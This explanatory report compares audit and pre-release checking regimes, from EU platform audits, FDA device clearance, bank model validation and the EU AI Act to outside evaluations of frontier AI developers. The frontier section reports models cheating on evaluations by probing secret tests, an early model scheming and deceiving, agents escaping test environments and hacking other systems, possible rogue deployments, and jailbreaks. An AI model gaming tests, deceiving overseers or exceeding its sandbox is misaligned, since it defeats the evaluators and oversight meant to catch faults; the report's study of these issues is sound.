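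Albert argues that X replaced FTI with an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The timing is consistent with this, but X's motive is hard to prove, and Albert accepts that the Act does not require platforms to keep the same auditor. Whatever the motive, nobody independently checked in the second year whether X had fixed the faults that FTI reported. If a regulator had assigned the auditor, X could not have replaced it.

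On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to public data. It was the Commission's first fine under the Act. The Commission based the fine on its own investigation and legal findings, not on either audit. It was still investigating X's compliance with the systemic risk duties, where FTI had been most critical.

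FTI's audit wasn't a perfect guide to X's faults either. It concluded that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings at the time. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the advertising archive and researchers' access, and gave X six months to carry it out under closer supervision. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

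### Missing benchmarks and the third round

Auditors blame many of these weaknesses on the law, which lacks benchmarks for what counts as compliance. When the Commission consulted on its audit rules in 2023, large audit firms objected to setting the criteria themselves. They warned that results would be hard to compare and that setting the criteria could undermine their independence. The rules also require "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that auditors have rarely had to reach on subjects as loosely defined as risks to civic debate. The Commission kept the rules flexible so that good practice could develop.

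This defence fairly justifies differences between audits, but it is weaker for auditors who offer no interpretation at all. Holznagel argues that the Act itself is the criterion, so an auditor has to decide what "frequently" means, much as a lower court would. Two auditors might disagree, but regulators and the public could then compare their reasons.

A Commission official was more positive in November 2024, saying that auditors had worked "diligently" and that the first round was largely a success, as Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*. The official also said that many companies were already correcting faults and that a "loose" industry standard was emerging. This was an early judgment from an interested party, since the Commission wrote the audit rules and was still analysing the reports. However, the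 Commission may also have seen confidential evidence of careful work that was unavailable to the critics.

The two views are easier to reconcile for some duties than for others. Auditors have been fairly good at finding wrong numbers in transparency reports, because there are correct figures to check them against. They have contributed much less on systemic risks, which were a main reason for the audits.

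In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which is one of the vaguer duties. Under the guidelines, a platform can't rely only on users to state their age, and it should turn off location tracking and camera access for minors by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors specific measures to check. The third round of audits also covers a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on data for researchers.

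The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. Some were still missing on December 1, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so there is no full count of the audit opinions yet. Most companies now compare their protection of children with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and found the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

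Risk assessments now cover generative AI under nearly every kind of risk. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly described the images as coming from elsewhere. X is under investigation over such images made by its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor following the industry guidance would leave the investigators to decide whether X has assessed that risk properly.

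## Checks before sale or use: medical devices, bank models and the EU AI Act

Some regimes require a system to pass a check before anyone sells it or relies on it, whereas a company can keep running a hiring tool that does badly in a New York bias audit or a platform that gets a negative audit opinion in the EU. In the United States, medical devices need clearance from a regulator, and large banks generally validate their models before using them. The EU AI Act will require checks on "high-risk" systems, but not before December 2027.

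| Regime | Who checks | Against what | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The regulator, using the manufacturer's evidence | Usually a similar device that it cleared earlier | A significant change needs new clearance, unless the regulator approved it in advance |
| US bank models | The bank's own staff or a firm it hires | The model's purpose and the bank's own limits on error | The bank decides whether to validate again |
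| EU AI Act, most listed uses | The developer | The Act's requirements | The developer repeats the assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and many regulated products | An outside body | The Act's requirements and any product law | The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification |

### How medical devices get cleared

Suppose a company develops software that reads brain scans and moves likely strokes to the front of the doctor's queue. To sell it in the United States, the company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly all AI-enabled devices get this through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the FDA has already cleared, and doesn't normally need clinical data (Healthcare Brew, 2025). The company could pick an older stroke program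 and show that its own software catches about as many strokes in a set of stored scans.

This saves a lot of repeated testing for products that change little from one model to the next. It is less reassuring for AI, because two programs can have the same average accuracy and fail on different patients. The FDA may also have cleared the older program by comparing it with an even older one, so a chain of devices can be cleared with little clinical testing.

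Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on a review of 903 AI-enabled devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 of the devices (56%) when the FDA cleared them. The manufacturers of some of the other devices may have run studies that they didn't make public.

Clinical studies also vary in strength. In a retrospective study, researchers run the software on old scans with known diagnoses. In a prospective study, doctors use it on new patients, which can reveal that the software can't read images from a particular scanner, or that staff ignore its alerts. Even good results before sale may not carry over to everyday use. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong clinical data "frequently" did worse in varied real-world settings.

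### Early recalls

Two studies have used recalls to examine whether AI devices with less clinical evidence have more problems later. An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, as well as a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) analysed how long devices went before a recall.

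| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | The median recall came after 458 days |
| Recall risk without reported clinical evidence | 2.8 times the odds (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the hazard (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

In Lee and colleagues' study, 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. That figure overstates how many devices fail early, because some had several recalls and just 60 devices produced all 182. About 3.4% of all the devices studied had a recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% within five years. Most of the recalls (109) concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study should be good at finding. Companies had not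 resolved 108 of the 182 recalls when the study ended.

The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is less certain. If 4% of the devices with reported validation had a recall, odds 2.8 times as high for the other devices would mean that about 10% of them did. Ren and colleagues estimated a much smaller difference, and their interval includes no difference. They analysed fewer recalls and used a statistical method that shrinks weak associations towards zero, which may partly explain their smaller estimate. Neither study can show that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since a company that skips clinical studies may be less careful in other ways too.

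Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that more hospitals use their products, so more people can notice a fault. A poor device that few people use may never be recalled.

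Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would get useful devices to hospitals sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Testing the software alone would still miss some problems with how people use the devices. Ren and colleagues estimated a higher recall risk for devices with reports of incorrect use, though this estimate was also very uncertain.

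A manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months, but it generally needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The stroke company, for example, could commit to retraining on new scans and releasing an update only if the new version still caught at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test. The FDA would review this method beforehand, leaving the company to check each update's results. TechTarget reports that at the end of 2024 the agency finalised non-binding guidance to simplify the approval of AI devices, and that it had authorised over 1,200 of them by July 2025.

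### How banks validate their models

Large US banks check their own models, including those that score loan applications, under guidance that regulators first issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The validators can be the bank's employees or outsiders it hires. They are supposed to provide "effective challenge", which means knowing enough to criticise the model, being independent enough to be objective, and having enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Few AI audit rules require auditors to have that standing.

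For the loan scorer, the validators' work would have three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** They ask why the developer chose these inputs and this training data, and whether its own tests support those choices.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers who scored between 60 and 70 would default, and 6% did, the bank should find out why.
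- **Ongoing monitoring.** They keep checking whether the model still works as the bank's customers, products and markets change.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but should then limit what it does with the model or monitor it more closely. The same principles apply to a vendor's software, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank could still run the loan scorer on its own past loans and check how well the scores predicted repayment.

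Banks have a strong reason to validate their models well, because they lose money when a model misjudges who will repay. They have less reason to look for harm to other people. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and an unfair refusal costs the bank only the profit on a loan it never made. A validator could therefore find that the scorer predicts defaults well without checking for its nine-point age gap. Separate lending laws cover discrimination, but a bank's validation report does not necessarily show that it has obeyed them.

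The 2026 revision made the guidance explicitly unenforceable. A bank that doesn't comply will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies argue that the right checks depend on the bank and how it uses the model. This is reasonable for minor models, where full validation might waste money. For important models, unenforceable guidance gives examiners less basis for objecting when a bank's validation is weak.

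The change may matter a good deal, because banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models. Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often examiners made banks repair or drop models under the old guidance, or whether they do so less often now.

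The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that runs a customer chatbot therefore has to work out the right controls from its general risk practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, mentions a planned request for information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

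The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk for one of two reasons. Its use may be on a list in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. Or the AI may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The loan scorer is on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the duties as they now stand. The main ones would affect the scorer's developer as follows:

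- **Documentation.** Before the sale, it must describe the scorer's purpose, design, data and tests in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the scorer complies, and then keep the description up to date.
- **Logging.** The software must record events automatically. The developer must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, which might not be long enough for an applicant who asks about a refusal eight months later.
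- **Human oversight.** Loan officers must be able to understand the scorer's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, and overrule it.
- **Accuracy.** The scorer must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and resist errors and attacks. The developer must state the level in the instructions.

The developer must also manage risks, check the quality of its data and run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI.

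Most of these duties require something to be in place, and an authority can check fairly easily whether it is. Whether accuracy is "appropriate" is much harder to judge. The Act gives no figure, and one that suits a loan scorer would be wrong for an exam-marking program. When the Act was still a proposal, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) described it as a good starting point but urged lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. Lawmakers left much of that work to technical standards.

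### Who does the checking in Europe

Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside check before sale. Developers of all other listed systems, including software for hiring, lending or welfare, do their own assessments. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The developer confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match that documentation.

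The loan scorer's developer could therefore complete the procedure without anyone outside the company seeing the scorer. The developer should already have tested the software, but the assessment itself consists largely of comparing documents with requirements, and those documents will not include the age gap if the tests missed it.

An outside check goes further and is done by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated as competent to assess products. The developer can generally choose which one. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can get the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can get access to the model itself only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. It also carries out periodic audits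 after the sale.

The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that the developer of a biometric system may do its own assessment if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do it. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's advance approval of updates, except that for most listed uses nobody outside the company reviews the plan.

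For AI in products, the developer follows the procedure in the law that covers the product. The stroke software would generally already need a notified body under EU medical device law, and that body would add the AI Act's requirements to its review. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following official standards. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer that adds high-risk AI can still avoid the check, but only if it also follows standards or equivalent EU specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

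There are practical reasons for so much self-assessment. The EU already lets manufacturers declare that many ordinary products meet its rules, few organisations could assess every hiring tool in Europe, and authorities can investigate and fine a developer later. But a developer that assesses itself has at least as much reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Partly for this reason, Mökander and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards for internal checks. The final Act still relies mainly on the threat of later enforcement.

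The 2026 amendments do stop developers from choosing their own assessor in one small group of cases. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the check when a system needs an outside one and either runs on its developer's own general-purpose model or belongs to a very large online platform. The Commission appoints a notified body to do the work on its behalf, and the developer pays. This resembles Gujarat's use of assigned auditors, but it will cover few AI systems because most listed uses need no outside check.

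### Late standards and later dates

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that date, EU lawmakers postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Duties start for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
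| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Systems for public authorities must comply even if they were in use before the duties began |

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling new copies of the same model. A developer that starts selling the loan scorer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without any assessment. The exemption avoids disrupting banks that already use the scorer, but it gives the developer a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would close the age gap. The welfare score from the earlier example would have to comply by August 2030, because a public authority uses it.

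Standards matter because a developer that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the developer meets the duties the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and lists it if it reflects the law accurately.

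The only such standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. It took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, three months after the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it. The standard covers procedures, so a company could follow it and still not know how accurate its loan-scoring system has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which seems too strong.

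Other standards are still in draft. The cybersecurity standard is forecast for publication in January 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*) and the logging standard in May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). If the Commission again needs about three months, developers will have only a few months to apply the logging standard before the duties begin. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on drafts that do well in public consultation. They will leave comments on those drafts for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Developers will get the standards sooner, but the standards may contain faults already identified in the consultation.

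No developer has yet had to assess a system under these high-risk rules, and no authority has had to decide whether to believe a self-assessment. Notified bodies will have to work out some of their methods as they go. Davis and colleagues point out that the Act requires audits of quality management but gives little guidance on which parts of a system the audits should cover, who should take part, or what qualities to evaluate.

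### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that want something to show buyers in the meantime can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A certification body, which should meet ISO/IEC 42006, visits the company. It checks that the company has a policy on AI, has made particular people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

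Suppose the loan scorer's developer has a certificate. The bank learns that an outsider has seen the developer's procedure for assessing bias and some evidence that staff follow it. It doesn't learn how biased the scorer is, because the standard sets no limit on an age gap. The developer could record the nine-point age gap, explain in writing why it considers the gap acceptable, and keep its certificate.

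The certificate may not cover the scorer. A company chooses which of its activities to have certified, and can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies the omission. The bank should check that the certificate covers the team that builds the scorer, and ask separately for the test results. It also shouldn't treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001, unlike EN 18286, doesn't provide a presumption of conformity.

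These certificates are decent evidence that a developer could find and fix a problem, but weak evidence that there isn't one. They are still useful, because a developer that keeps no record of versions or complaints will struggle to fix a fault even when a customer reports it, and a small bank can't inspect every supplier itself.

### DNA software that can meet its standard

A standard about testing can have the same weakness. Crime laboratories use software to interpret DNA mixtures, such as a swab from a shoe that several people have worn. An analyst enters the DNA data and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

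LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unknown person did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, report that 91 US laboratories use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

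Each laboratory must run its own validation study before it uses such software in real cases. A court mainly needs to know which kinds of sample the software can handle, because a fresh sample from two unrelated people is much easier to analyse than a degraded one from five relatives. A US standard from 2020, ASB 018, sets out what the study should include. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five STRmix validation studies from four laboratories with this standard. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, yet no laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample.

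| What the standard aims for | What laboratories did |
|---|---|
| Test the analyst and the software together | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors. When New York City's analysts had to estimate it, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples |
| Decide beforehand what counts as good enough | Maryland found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and called its performance "as expected", without having set a limit |
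| Run enough tests | To see whether repeated runs agree, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York City used eight samples of various sizes |
| Restrict use where the software fails | New York City assumed that trained analysts would spot certain errors, but didn't test whether they could. Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution" |

The standard's wording makes this possible. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, which they can do without setting any limit on errors. The standard describes determining limits on use as a purpose of validation, but doesn't require a laboratory to state any limits.

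Jin and colleagues cite a federal court that counted a program's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting its results as evidence. Other federal courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. Judges are therefore willing to enforce limits, but they depend on laboratories to set them.

The study used a public collection that held only five of the probably around 100 STRmix validation studies in the United States. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. The researchers also chose the most lenient reading wherever the standard was ambiguous, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the five. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software. But readers can check the standard's wording themselves, and the gap between its aims and its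 requirements doesn't depend on how many laboratories have used it.

There are still good reasons to have a laboratory standard. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences found wide-ranging faults in forensic science and recommended standards as part of the remedy. Without a standard, each laboratory could choose its own questions, and a defence lawyer would have no agreed list to hold it to. Loose wording is also useful because laboratories differ in their equipment and in the samples they receive. The European consumer group ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, makes a similar case for that standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the main benefit of EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

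Jin and colleagues want better standards that set specific minimum tests and name the party responsible for each. They also suggest that people from outside the laboratories help draft them, since laboratories tend to prefer flexibility. A revised ASB 018 could let each laboratory choose its samples and its limit on errors, as long as it wrote both down before testing and then listed the kinds of sample for which errors exceeded the limit.

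## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

No US law requires a frontier developer to let outsiders check a model before its release, and the first compulsory audits of these companies, in Illinois, do not begin until 2028. Outsiders have tested many models at the companies' invitation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that this practice depends on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, and warns that working on their terms narrows the purpose of evaluation.

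### Testing by invitation

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test models before release. Among the non-profits, METR studies how well models can work on their own, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff, while Apollo had 15 to 20 employees.

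Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. Even in the arrangements with the most access that Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators could only query the model, read its reasoning and a few internal documents, test versions with weaker safeguards, and accept the company's private assurances on some points. Brundage and colleagues knew of one staff interview across all these arrangements. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

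METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version of it and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. The finding that the model cheats is still useful, because people will trust it with long tasks.

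In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an interface and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not check whether Anthropic had followed its own safety policies or whether the model had particular alignment properties. A reader told only that "METR evaluated the model before release" could easily assume it had checked both.

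The companies also had some control over what METR published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. Readers can't compare the drafts to check whether either company softened a finding.

METR had broader access in a pilot that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how it used them internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This judgement about what could happen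 depends partly on how closely each company watches its own agents, so METR could hardly have reached it by testing public products.

The published evidence comes mostly from the companies that take part in audits most readily. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had regular relationships with outside testers, that Google DeepMind often mentioned testers without naming them, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release.

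### Findings that changed a model or a safeguard

In a few documented cases, outside testers found a fault and the company fixed it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take over its session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That month Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic said it had restructured the safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

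In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and reported that it had largely fixed the problem. The warning may have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic would probably have kept training an early version anyway.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have led to more changes in the documents than in the models. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR asked for more evidence. As a result, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

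A later review was much more critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic then gave METR another confidential document for an updated review, with an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the survey questions.

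These exchanges suggest that companies act on some kinds of findings more easily than others. OpenAI could repair a specific vulnerability in a day, and CAISI could check the repair by trying the attack again. Nobody can settle whether a catastrophic risk is "low" by rerunning a test, so a dispute about it may lead only to better arguments. No outsider stopped a release that the company wanted in any of these cases.

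### Four levels of assurance

Outside assessments of frontier developers range from a week of queries to months of interviews, and companies can describe all of them as independent. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to distinguish these assessments. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

Suppose a company claims that it has disclosed every large model it has trained. At AAL-1, auditors have little more than the company's written statement. At AAL-2, they can look at records of how the company allocated its computing power, but it could leave a data centre out of them. At AAL-3, auditors monitor the company's computing for years and account for how it was used, so a large secret training run should show up as a gap. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be forging the records,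 so they inspect the chips themselves and make unannounced visits.

| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks; queries to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; output probabilities, internal records and interviews across the company | Carelessness, and results the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
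| AAL-3 (high) | Years; the internals of every model, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; chips altered by a supplier | Several million dollars a year |

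Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. The assurance levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

They placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and counted METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report among the first audits to reach that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that the two highest levels might be feasible during 2027 if investment began soon.

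METR's study of Anthropic from August to October 2026 had some features of an AAL-2 audit, since it lasted for months and included interviews with staff. But it covered only how much AI was speeding up research. An AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's wider practices, and nobody seems to have published one yet.

In a narrower audit, the auditors may examine the best-known model while the company runs riskier ones internally, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Auditors who test only the model can also miss warnings from staff. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned about security months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper relied on company emails and reported that the warnings went unheeded. An evaluator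 with ten days of queries could not have found those emails, but an AAL-2 auditor, who would interview staff and read records of how the company made its decisions, might have.

Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments or could sell them, including METR, Apollo, AVERI and UL Solutions. These organisations would benefit if companies bought more and deeper audits. That is a reason for caution about the proposal's recommendation of AAL-2, but there is less reason to doubt its distinctions between the levels, because readers can apply them to any published audit, including those by the same organisations.

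### What the law requires, and when

| Measure | Outside assessment it calls for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None; developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None; similar disclosure | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance | Enacted in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
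| EU code of practice | Evaluation by independent outsiders, with exceptions | In use; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Six companies have promised to hire one by December 31 |

Illinois's audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, would reach the computing threshold in just under four months. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of an audit, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up with little revenue, however capable its model. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by performance, as anything within a year of the state of the art.

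The Illinois law requires a large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. But on testing for catastrophic risks, the developer's published framework only has to describe its approach to using third parties, so the audit doesn't guarantee that outsiders test the models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes both provisions.

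The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a single AAL-2 audit would also cost about $1 million, so the fine alone gives a large company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity, or customers who ask to see the audit, may matter more.

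California and New York rely on disclosure. Their laws require companies to publish written promises that outsiders can hold them to, but don't require anyone independent to check whether companies keep them. Brundage and colleagues compared the two states' rules and found that the laws fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, and leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

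### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show they comply. As of January 2026, most leading Western developers had signed it, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The code requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before and after release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can show that a model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Only a few hundred people work in the field, so the second exception could apply fairly often.

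Under the code, evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what this means in practice. The code is clearer about time, which it usually sets at 20 business days. METR had ten to test Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic would not necessarily rely on that test to meet the code. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement even among specialists about what outside assessments should cover or how companies should disclose the results and act on them.

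Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the Illinois fine for a first violation. The Commission therefore has much more power than any US state to make a developer change its behaviour.

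The Commission may soon use these powers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

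Some lawyers argue that the Commission can't investigate these incidents because the Act exempts research. If they are right, the exemption would cover the period when a company trains and tests a model, which is also when outsiders tend to have the least access. The counterargument is that an agent that hacks another company's system has affected people outside the laboratory, whatever its developer was using it for. As of early December, the question was unresolved.

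### Washington's voluntary reviews and the bills in Congress

The US government can also see models before release, if the developer agrees. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

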